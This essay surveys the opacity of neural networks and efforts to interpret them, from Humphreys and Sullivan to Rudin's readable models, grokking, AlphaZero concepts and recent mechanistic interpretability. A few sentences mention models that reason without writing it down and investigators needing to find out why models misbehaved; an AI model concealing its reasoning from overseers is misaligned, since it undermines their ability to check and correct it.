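Physicists measure both mass and energy in gigaelectronvolts (GeV). Two photons of 62.5 GeV each that fly apart in opposite directions give a mass of 125 GeV, and so do two photons of 88.4 GeV each at right angles. Most photon pairs come from other processes, and their calculated masses spread smoothly over a wide range. Higgs bosons add a small bump at 125 GeV.

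A student who has learned this formula can use it elsewhere. It follows from special relativity, and it also gives the mass of the neutral pion, a much lighter particle that decays into two photons. A single weight in the loan network has no use outside the network.

Experts can also check one another's work. Two teams at CERN used different detectors and found the bump at about the same mass. A critic can challenge one step, such as how a team measured the photons' energies, while accepting the rest. If a second bank trained its own network and got different recommendations, nobody could point to the step where one network went wrong. If the recommendations matched, the two networks might still share a flaw in their data.

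These may be differences of degree, as a defender can reply, but they are large enough to determine whether anyone could ever finish examining the model. Reading 300 billion weights at one per second would take about 9,500 years, and the reader would still have to work out what the weights do together.

The comparison does show that most people accept the Higgs boson on trust, so the demand claim would be untenable if it required each of us to follow an explanation before relying on a theory. The claim is more plausible if it requires only that somebody can follow the explanation and that others can check that person's reasoning.

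### What can be hidden

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of opacity in his work on computer simulations. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, quotes his definition of the strongest kind, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone at a given time if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. Particle physics is not essentially opaque to most laypeople, because they could learn it with enough time and teaching, but the loan network may be essentially opaque to everyone.

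According to the summary in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things people may not know about a program: how the algorithm works as a whole, how it has been implemented in code, and how a particular run went, including the hardware and the input data. A program that prints tide tables can go wrong at each of these points. Adding up 37 cosine curves may be a poor method for an estuary. If the method is sound, a programmer may have entered angles in degrees where the code expects radians. If the code is also correct, someone may have loaded the fitted numbers for a different harbour before a particular run.

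With a neural network, engineers can usually read the code and keep a record of the run. The run can still produce unexpected results because computers round numbers. With standard precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6, so a chip that adds in a different order can produce a slightly different network. But the main gap in people's knowledge is the algorithm that the network acquired in training. Humphreys calls this *representational opacity*. Ratti explains that what a network has learned about its subject is spread over many units, and nobody can tell what it refers to without further analysis.

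Some models are opaque only because their owners keep them secret. Doboszewski and Elder mention COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to follow, so publishing the program would probably be enough to remove the opacity. The loan network, however, would remain opaque even if its weights were published.

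Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable if they can check its results with independent methods. Even then, the astronomers may have no idea why the method produced a particular result.

### Sullivan's argument that the link matters more

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes understanding a model from using the model to understand a phenomenon. Opacity clearly limits understanding of the model itself. She argues that the main limit on understanding the phenomenon is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to it.

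She starts with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours stays if three of them match it (37.5 per cent) and moves if only two do (25 per cent). After enough moves the board is segregated, although the rule never requires most of a coin's neighbours to match it.

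Schelling's model shows how a city *could* become segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism, but it does not show that any city did. Limited evidence that such preferences matter in real cities came about twenty years later. Sullivan points out that in the meantime, Schelling's followers needed to know more about cities, not about the model. They could run it with coins or in any programming language, and could ignore the path of each coin.

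She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One, called *deep patient*, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people. In a test on 76,214 patients and 78 medical conditions, it predicted new diagnoses, including schizophrenia, more accurately than earlier methods. Joel Dudley, one of its developers, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". The network did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. The developers suspected the reason was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so being tested is weak evidence that a patient has the disease. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, not only on signs of disease.

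The second network classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. The link is much stronger in this case, because dermatologists already had good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, at least for the mostly white skin in the training photographs. The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it told them apart 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both faces and orientation. But the network also detected grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb, and other evidence counts against the theory.

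We can learn something about skin cancer from the second network but almost nothing about the origins of sexual orientation from the third. The networks are equally opaque, so Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty explains the difference.

This shows that the link matters, but not that opacity is harmless. If three plants stand in equally dry soil and the one with the most light grows best, we learn that plants need light, but we don't learn that they can do without water.

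The understanding of melanoma may come from the dermatologists' evidence, with the network only applying that evidence to new photographs. Sullivan replies that a model can still help to explain a phenomenon once its link to that phenomenon is established, as Schelling's does. This is convincing for Schelling's model, which shows how mild preferences add up to segregation, but less so for the mole classifier, because nobody can say how it gets from the photograph to the diagnosis.

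### Can anyone test the link without opening the model?

Critics of Sullivan object that people know the rule being computed in her other examples, but not in a trained neural network. She mentions a climate model that has to calculate factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. Programmers can do this in more than one way, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which, but only because everyone knows what a factorial is. With Schelling's model, too, people know the rule and ignore only how a computer carries it out. But nobody has a formula that gives the right answer for every possible image of a handwritten digit, even if the images are black and white and only 28 pixels wide and 28 high. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images of that size, or about 10²³⁶.

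Sullivan anticipates this objection and replies that researchers know how they trained and tested the network and have indirect ways to examine it. A *saliency map*, for instance, highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, and can show that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But each map concerns only one image, so a reassuring map for one wolf doesn't guarantee a reassuring map for the next.

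Knowing how a network was trained also doesn't fully tell us what it learned. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers after shuffling the labels at random, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck". The networks still learned to give the assigned label for almost every training image, although they could do so only by memorising. The same kind of network, trained in the same way, can therefore either find a pattern or store a list. Tests on new images can rule out mere memorising, but if the wolves in those images also stand in snow, the tests can't rule out that the network relies on the snow.

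The critics' best point is that link uncertainty and opacity are not separate. To learn whether *deep patient* is linked to the causes of disease or to doctors' habits, someone has to find out which features of the records affect its predictions, and this is knowledge about both the model and the link. Still, its developers formed their suspicion by noticing where the network failed, without tracing any weights. So Sullivan seems right that researchers can understand a phenomenon without following every step of a model, though they also seem to need to know what the model relies on, as her critics argue.

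In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) thinks Sullivan has identified the wrong uncertainty. Elsewhere, Sullivan compares machine-learning models with toy models, which are highly simplified models such as Schelling's. Jensen argues that this comparison overstates machine-learning models' role in explanation. She classes them instead as *phenomenological models*, which are based on data but do not specify the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies they capture. She calls this gap "mechanism uncertainty".

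That describes *deep patient* well. Schelling lacked evidence that his mechanism operates in cities, while the developers of *deep patient* have plenty of evidence that medical records predict schizophrenia but no mechanism. In practice the two views recommend similar work, since the clinical trials and long-term studies that Sullivan suggests for reducing link uncertainty could also be used to look for Jensen's mechanisms.

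### Features for which people have no concept

Particle physicists have a better chance than doctors of learning what a network relies on, because they understand their data better. Boge and de Regt describe an experiment in which Spencer Chang, Timothy Cohen and Bryan Ostdiek (2018) trained a network to pick out simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical new particle. The input included the momenta of the particles that reached the detector, but not the mass of whatever produced them, which physicists would calculate with a formula like the one for the two photons.

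To test whether the network used this mass anyway, the physicists sorted the collisions into ranges of mass and weighted them so that every range counted equally. For example, each collision received a weight of 1/200 in a range containing 200 collisions and 1/10 in a range containing 10. This flattened the bump that marks a new particle. A network that had been very successful now failed badly. It had evidently extracted the mass from the momenta, although no one had programmed it to.

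This is encouraging, but the physicists could remove the mass only because they already had the concept of mass. If the network had relied on a quantity nobody had thought of, they would not have known what to remove.

Boge and de Regt think this could happen. Their evidence includes a well-known photograph of a panda. After researchers added a faint pattern of noise, the photograph looked the same to people, but a network classified it as a gibbon, more confidently than it had classified the original as a panda. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues built a set of training images in which the only features useful for telling the classes apart were ones that faint noise can disturb. A network trained on these images did well on ordinary ones. These features are therefore real patterns in photographs, even though people don't notice them, and a network that relies on them isn't simply malfunctioning.

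Boge and de Regt compare such features to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour *grue*. Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. This seems artificial to us, but anyone who started with *grue* and its counterpart *bleen* would need a date to define *green*. Evolution may have given us the concepts that helped our ancestors, and the most useful concepts for sorting a billion collisions a second may be different.

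In de Regt's account, scientists understand a phenomenon through an intelligible theory, and Boge and de Regt add that theories are built from concepts. On this view, a network could lead physicists to a new particle through features they cannot grasp, and they would not understand the discovery. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue, more optimistically, that partly understanding a complex, accurate model can teach scientists more about a phenomenon than fully understanding a simple, inaccurate one. Boge and de Regt grant this for models that people partly understand, but say the advantage disappears when a model is completely unintelligible.

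So far this worry is hypothetical, since the fragile features come from photographs and the hidden feature in the physics experiment turned out to be familiar. Boge and de Regt also describe a case in which the hidden feature was disappointingly simple. Physicists trained a network to compress and reconstruct images of *jets*, the sprays of particles that come from quarks. It reconstructed ordinary jets well and jets from top quarks badly, so it seemed able to flag unfamiliar physics. But when Thorben Finke and colleagues trained a network on top-quark jets and gave it ordinary jets as the anomalies, it did "worse than picking anomalies randomly". Top-quark jets have more structure, and the network reconstructed complicated images badly whether or not they were new. The physicists had mistaken this sensitivity to complexity for an ability to detect novelty, and they discovered the mistake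 by changing the data, without interpreting the network's weights.

### A network that predicts orbits

Judging what a network has learned is easier when the right answer is known, so Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used planetary orbits. Kepler could predict where planets would go from the shapes of their orbits, and Newton later found the law of force behind those shapes. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's law.

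They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and turned each into a sequence of positions. A position was a pair of coordinates, each rounded to one of 7,000 values, so neighbouring values were about two million kilometres apart. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict what came next in a sequence. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it had not encountered in training.

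The researchers did not look for Newton's law in the weights. They reasoned that someone who has grasped a law needs only a few examples to apply it to a new task. So they trained the network a little further, this time to give the gravitational force on a planet. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network's answers for the remaining points were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and then used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's m₁m₂/r². One was

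F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which does not contain the distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with a simple model that received the true masses and positions, the search found Newton's law every time.

That comparison is not entirely fair. The simpler model was given the planets' masses, but the orbits contained almost no information about them, because a planet's acceleration does not depend on its own mass and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another. Newton could not have calculated the force from such data. The five formulas may also be the result of searching for order in bad predictions, rather than five laws that the network contained.

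But two other tests avoid the problem with the masses. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that each planet's mass dropped out, and the network still did badly. In another, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and gave it some of the correct answers for each pair. The formula search then gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong. So these networks predicted orbits almost perfectly without acquiring anything that helped them find the force.

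### Kepler's method or Newton's

A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. Liu and colleagues found that the original network lacked a good map of space. Training started from unrelated lists of numbers for the 7,000 coordinate values, so nothing marked neighbouring values as close together. Training only partly corrected this, and a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks exact coordinates and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up.

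They then varied how many past positions a network could use. If it has only the last two, it can predict the next one roughly by

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term bends the path towards the Sun, so the network has to calculate something equivalent to the force. With a hundred past positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler might have done.

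Liu and colleagues tested whether they could read these quantities off the networks' internal activity with a simple weighted sum. They scored the match from 0 to 1:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks with short memories came close to Newton's method, and networks with long memories came close to Kepler's. The networks with long memories predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the networks by accuracy would have kept Kepler's method and discarded Newton's.

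This doesn't contradict the earlier result. Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation in which every sun had the same mass. They showed that a network's activity contains the force, but not that the network can apply it to new tasks. They also used Newton's laws to decide what to look for. They tried a memory of two positions because the laws need only two, and they searched for the force because Newton had described it. Researchers who study schizophrenia have no comparable theory to guide their search.

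The networks with long memories had not learned anything false either. A planet that is subject only to the Sun's gravity does move in an ellipse, and someone who knows the shape of that ellipse understands something about where the planet will go. But Newton's law, unlike the ellipse, also gives a reason to expect tides.

In other cases the possible mechanisms contradict each other. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that this is usual for the kind of data on which machine learning does best. Many incompatible mechanisms fit such data about equally well, so neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that a model has found the right one. For example, Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity are incompatible, but training a network only on the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn would hardly favour either. Astronomers could tell the theories apart by Mercury's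 orbit because both predict exactly how far it should turn. Researchers can also compare two opaque networks on a new case where their predictions differ, but the result would show only which network predicted better, without explaining why.

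## Can the rules a model has learned be recovered?

When many incompatible mechanisms fit the same data, it is hard to tell which one is at work. But it may be easier to find a model that people can read, because some of the models that predict about equally well may be simple. Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals should build models from readable rules instead of training an opaque model and trying to explain it afterwards.

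### Three rules instead of COMPAS

One of Rudin's examples concerns COMPAS, the secret program for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. It can take in more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search for the best short list of rules for defendants in Broward County, Florida. The resulting list predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
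- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. It therefore predicts that a 22-year-old with two earlier offences will be arrested again, but that a 30-year-old with the same record will not. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS. Also in 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions made correct predictions for 67 per cent of defendants in the same county, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

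The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Let L(f) be the error rate of a model f, and let f* be the most accurate model of the kind under consideration. The *Rashomon set* contains every model for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that people will accept. If the best model is wrong 33 per cent of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is wrong at most 34 per cent of the time. Rudin argues that a large set probably contains at least one readable model. In later work with Lesia Semenova and others, she adds that noisy data tend to make the set larger. Whether someone is arrested again depends on many things that no file records, such as whether they find a job, so a complicated model has little to gain over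 a crude one.

Rudin also thinks explaining an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about the other 10 per cent. If it agreed in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. This argument is good when people could have found the rules without the opaque model, but weaker when training produces a rule nobody would have thought of.

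### Where simple models keep up

Simple models often do about as well as complex ones at predicting what will happen to people from a table of facts about them. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies of medical predictions that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient. In the comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage on average. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a contest in which 160 teams predicted how children's lives would turn out, using almost 13,000 facts about each family. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four inputs.

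Readable models are less accurate than opaque ones on some tables of data. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that a large pretrained network predicted more accurately, on average, than earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Anyone who wants a readable model has to check how much less accurate it is on the data at hand.

Images and language are much harder. Unlike a person's age, a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a model first has to build useful features out of thousands of pixels. Rudin's group tried to make this step readable with a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of photographs it was trained on. It might match a bird's head to the head of a known woodpecker. The network was nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, but opaque layers still determine which parts count as similar. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues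 showed that noise or image compression that people hardly notice could change the matches. For language, nobody has written a readable set of rules that performs nearly as well as a large neural network.

### Addition on a clock

The alternative is to train a network and then work out which rules it has learned. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a small network that adds numbers *modulo* 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A clock adds modulo 12, so seven hours after 9 o'clock it is 4 o'clock.

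Most people would add 9 and 7 and subtract 12, but they could also use angles. Each hour on a clock face is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 7 becomes 210, which add up to 480. Taking away a full turn of 360 leaves 120 degrees, which is 4 o'clock.

The network uses angles too, on a circle with 113 positions. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles x and y with these identities:

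cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 270 and 210 degrees on the clock, this gives

cosine: 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5

sine: (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87

which are the cosine and sine of 120 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On the clock, 4 would score 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 would score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side, would score −1.

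With 113 positions, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so on a single circle a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by using five circles at once. Adding one to a number moves it 14 positions round the first circle and 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions round the others. If all five circles were weighted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers next to it about −2.

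Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Its errors grew when they removed any one of the five circles from its output, and its error measure fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except the circles. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer with short formulas of sines and cosines, and its accuracy did not change.

The recovered rule also explains a jump in the network's accuracy during training. Nanda and colleagues trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, so it had only memorised answers. After roughly 10,000 passes through the data, it rather suddenly began to get nearly all the other pairs right, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. By measuring how much the network relied on the five circles, Nanda and colleagues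 found that the circles had been forming for thousands of passes before the jump. The jump came when the training procedure, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers.

This explanation is rule-like and exact, since adding angles always gives the right remainder. But the network follows the rule only approximately, and the five circles account for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. The explanation is not intuitive, since hardly anyone would have guessed that a network adds whole numbers with trigonometry. Still, anyone who knows some trigonometry can understand it, and can tell without calculating that adding 113 to either input leaves the answer unchanged, because this only adds full turns to the angles.

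Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work on a tiny network trained on a single task. Other networks can learn the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that changing the training settings produces different circuits for modular addition, and argues that these are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks follow the same rule therefore depends partly on how much detail the rule includes.

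### The right answer by the wrong route

Adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more gives the right output every time, but the network doesn't work this way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this description *behaviourally faithful*, because its outputs match the network's. For an explanation to be *explanatorily faithful*, its intermediate steps must also match the network's activity, layer by layer. The account with the five circles comes close to this. From here on, "faithful explanation" means one that is explanatorily faithful.

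How closely an explanation must match a network depends on what people want it for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a saying among researchers that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. An explanation that covers 95 per cent of a network's activity may be enough to adjust the network's behaviour, but not to guarantee that it will never do something dangerous.

A faithful explanation could also involve steps that nobody can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for concepts that matter to what a network does but that no explanation, however good, can translate into human terms. The faint patterns that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon might be alien concepts. The five circles are not, and neither is any concept that people lack but could learn.

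According to the strong form of the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, as long as it belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". According to the weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people as much time as they need, along with notes, computers and good explanations. The idea is close to Deutsch's view that humans are universal explainers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability needs at least the weak form to be true, but they give no argument for either form.

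### Is the optimism justified?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect that researchers can recover something, because a network that does well on new cases must have learned a pattern that allows a shorter description. The addition network is an impressive example, since a few lines of trigonometry describe what more than 200,000 weights do. But a short description may not help anyone understand, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, compressing a file makes it shorter without making it clearer.

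The strong form is also hard to test until somebody defines the complexity classes, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to future work. If researchers failed to understand a network, a defender could always say that the network belonged to a higher class than humans do. The weak form needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variation that an explanation accounts for, but this could be misleading if the unexplained remainder is what matters. The remainder was harmless in the addition network, but in a network that usually behaves well it might include the rare cases of bad behaviour.

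Interpretability may not need even the weak form. An engineer who wants to know whether a network identifies wolves by the snow behind them has to understand only that one thing about the network. The weak form is necessary only for the more ambitious aim of explaining most of what a network does.

An alien concept is also hard to tell from a familiar one that researchers are looking at in the wrong way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime number turn multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Researchers had analysed these networks with the waves that had worked for addition and found a jumble of all frequencies, which suggested a different and less readable algorithm. The paper shows that the jumble came from the method of analysis.

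Multiplication modulo 7, for example, can be done by adding exponents. The powers of 3, from 3¹ to 3⁶, leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7, which covers every number from 1 to 6. Since 4 and 5 are the remainders of 3⁴ and 3⁵, adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁹. The remainders repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ leaves the same remainder as 3³, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6. The network is therefore adding on a clock again, with the numbers in a different order round the dial.

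This result should encourage optimists, because a network that looked unreadable turned out to follow a rule that mathematicians had developed long before anyone trained it. But researchers who have no such theory to try may not know why they fail to read a network. Its concepts may be alien, or the researchers may have missed the right way of looking at them.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

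Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn concepts that a machine developed on its own. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became much stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

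AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger all along the chosen line. They represented this pattern as a list of numbers v. If z⁺ is the network's activity at some point in the chosen line and z⁻ its activity at the same point in a rejected line, then v has to satisfy

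v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. For plans that *avoid* something, the inequality is reversed. Among the lists that met these conditions, they looked for one with as few large numbers as possible, so that each concept would be simple.

They then discarded most of the candidates. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and tested whether this version improved on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To check that a concept was new, they compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games, and kept the concept only if it could be described better using the positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 27 per cent of the remaining concepts.

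The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would play. The results, which Schut and colleagues report without names, were:

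| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, and then brought it back. The weakness would allow a queen sacrifice a few moves later. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the move "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and later solved two of the four new ones.

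All four players improved, but with so few puzzles, luck could account for much of the gain. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. The new puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues found that a computer student learned more from positions chosen for a concept than another did from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They didn't make this comparison with the grandmasters, who may have picked up AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts.

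Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, this supports only part of Explanatory Optimism. It would show that a machine can have concepts that are new to people yet learnable, but not that most of its concepts are like this, because Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters only concepts that had passed the teaching test. Many of the excluded concepts may have been useless or already familiar, but any alien concepts would probably have been excluded too. The grandmasters also learned from examples, so a player who found the right move may not have been able to state the rule behind it.

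### How far recovery has got on large models

Modern language models have millions of *neurons*, units whose activity the network calculates at each layer. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, they had more success in 2023 when they looked for combinations of neurons that stood for concepts. By 2024 and 2025 this approach looked much less successful. Different teams mapped the same model differently, concepts that had seemed clear turned out to be vague, and the maps were generally no better than simpler methods for practical jobs such as lie detection.

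Researchers have nevertheless recovered parts of some calculations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, answers particular questions. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates features for Texas, then answers Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step to reach its answer. But the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even then it covered only part of the mechanism.

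In December 2025 Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. They now choose practical safety problems and measure whether their methods help solve them. Nanda had led the work that fully recovered the rules learned by the addition network.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, was more hopeful in October 2026, arguing that individual neurons had been readable all along. His main example was a neuron in an image network that he thinks responds to pointed shapes. Many researchers had taken its response to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars as a sign that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face.

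In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, he looked separately at what makes each neuron's activity rise and what makes it fall. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found one main function in about 90 per cent of cases and two related functions in another 7 per cent. He calls this audit preliminary.

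The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison, because the figures come from different models and different ways of judging what counts as interpretable. With a random sample of 500 neurons, the 70 per cent figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still combine unrelated things.

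Nanda's other objection would hold even if every neuron had a single clear meaning. What a neuron does may depend on which others are active with it, and the neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs. To understand the addition network, Nanda and colleagues had to find out both that each unit followed a wave and how the network combined the waves. Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the founders of the field, has suggested that much of what happens in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

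Olah's company, Anthropic, has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. Another is that investigators need to find out why models have misbehaved. Both reasons concern urgency, so the change is only weak evidence that full recovery is impossible.

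Some newer tools show researchers a model's intermediate results but not the whole algorithm. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, though they present this as an early result. With such a lens, a researcher might see that a model represents Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin but still not know how the model gets from one step to the next.

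## Can natural language describe what a model does?

Reading concepts out of a network takes special tools, and most people who want to know why a model gave an answer would rather read the reason in a sentence. Such sentences come from three sources. When a bank's model turns down a loan, one program may calculate how much each fact about the applicant affected the score, and another may turn those numbers into a short narrative. A researcher may examine the network and label one of its parts "unstable employment". If the model is a chatbot, a user can ask it to explain its answer.

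The test of whether a sentence describes a model faithfully depends on where the sentence came from. A story has to match the calculation behind it, and the calculation has to match the network. A label for part of a network has to fit whatever activates that part, and changing the part has to change the output in the way one would expect from the label. A chatbot's account of its answer has to mention what actually led to that answer. Readers cannot check any of this from the sentence alone.

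### One story for two different models

SHAP, a popular method for calculating which inputs mattered, is based on an idea from game theory. It compares the model's output for one person with the average output and divides the difference among the inputs. An input's share is how much the average output changes when that input is set to the person's value, averaged over every possible order of setting the inputs.

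Suppose two banks score applicants only on whether they have a good income and a steady job, and that all four combinations are equally common:

| The applicant has | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | 80 |
| Only one of them | 80 | 64 |
| Neither | 32 | 64 |

The average score is 68 at both banks. Take an applicant who has both. At the first bank, fixing the income raises the average from 68 to 80, and fixing the job then adds nothing. In the other order the job adds 12 and the income nothing. At the second bank, whichever comes first adds 4 and the other adds 8. So the shares are

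first bank: (12 + 0)/2 = 6 for each input

second bank: (4 + 8)/2 = 6 for each input

Both banks can truthfully write that the applicant's income and job added six points each. But if the pass mark is 70 and the applicant loses the job, only the first bank will still lend.

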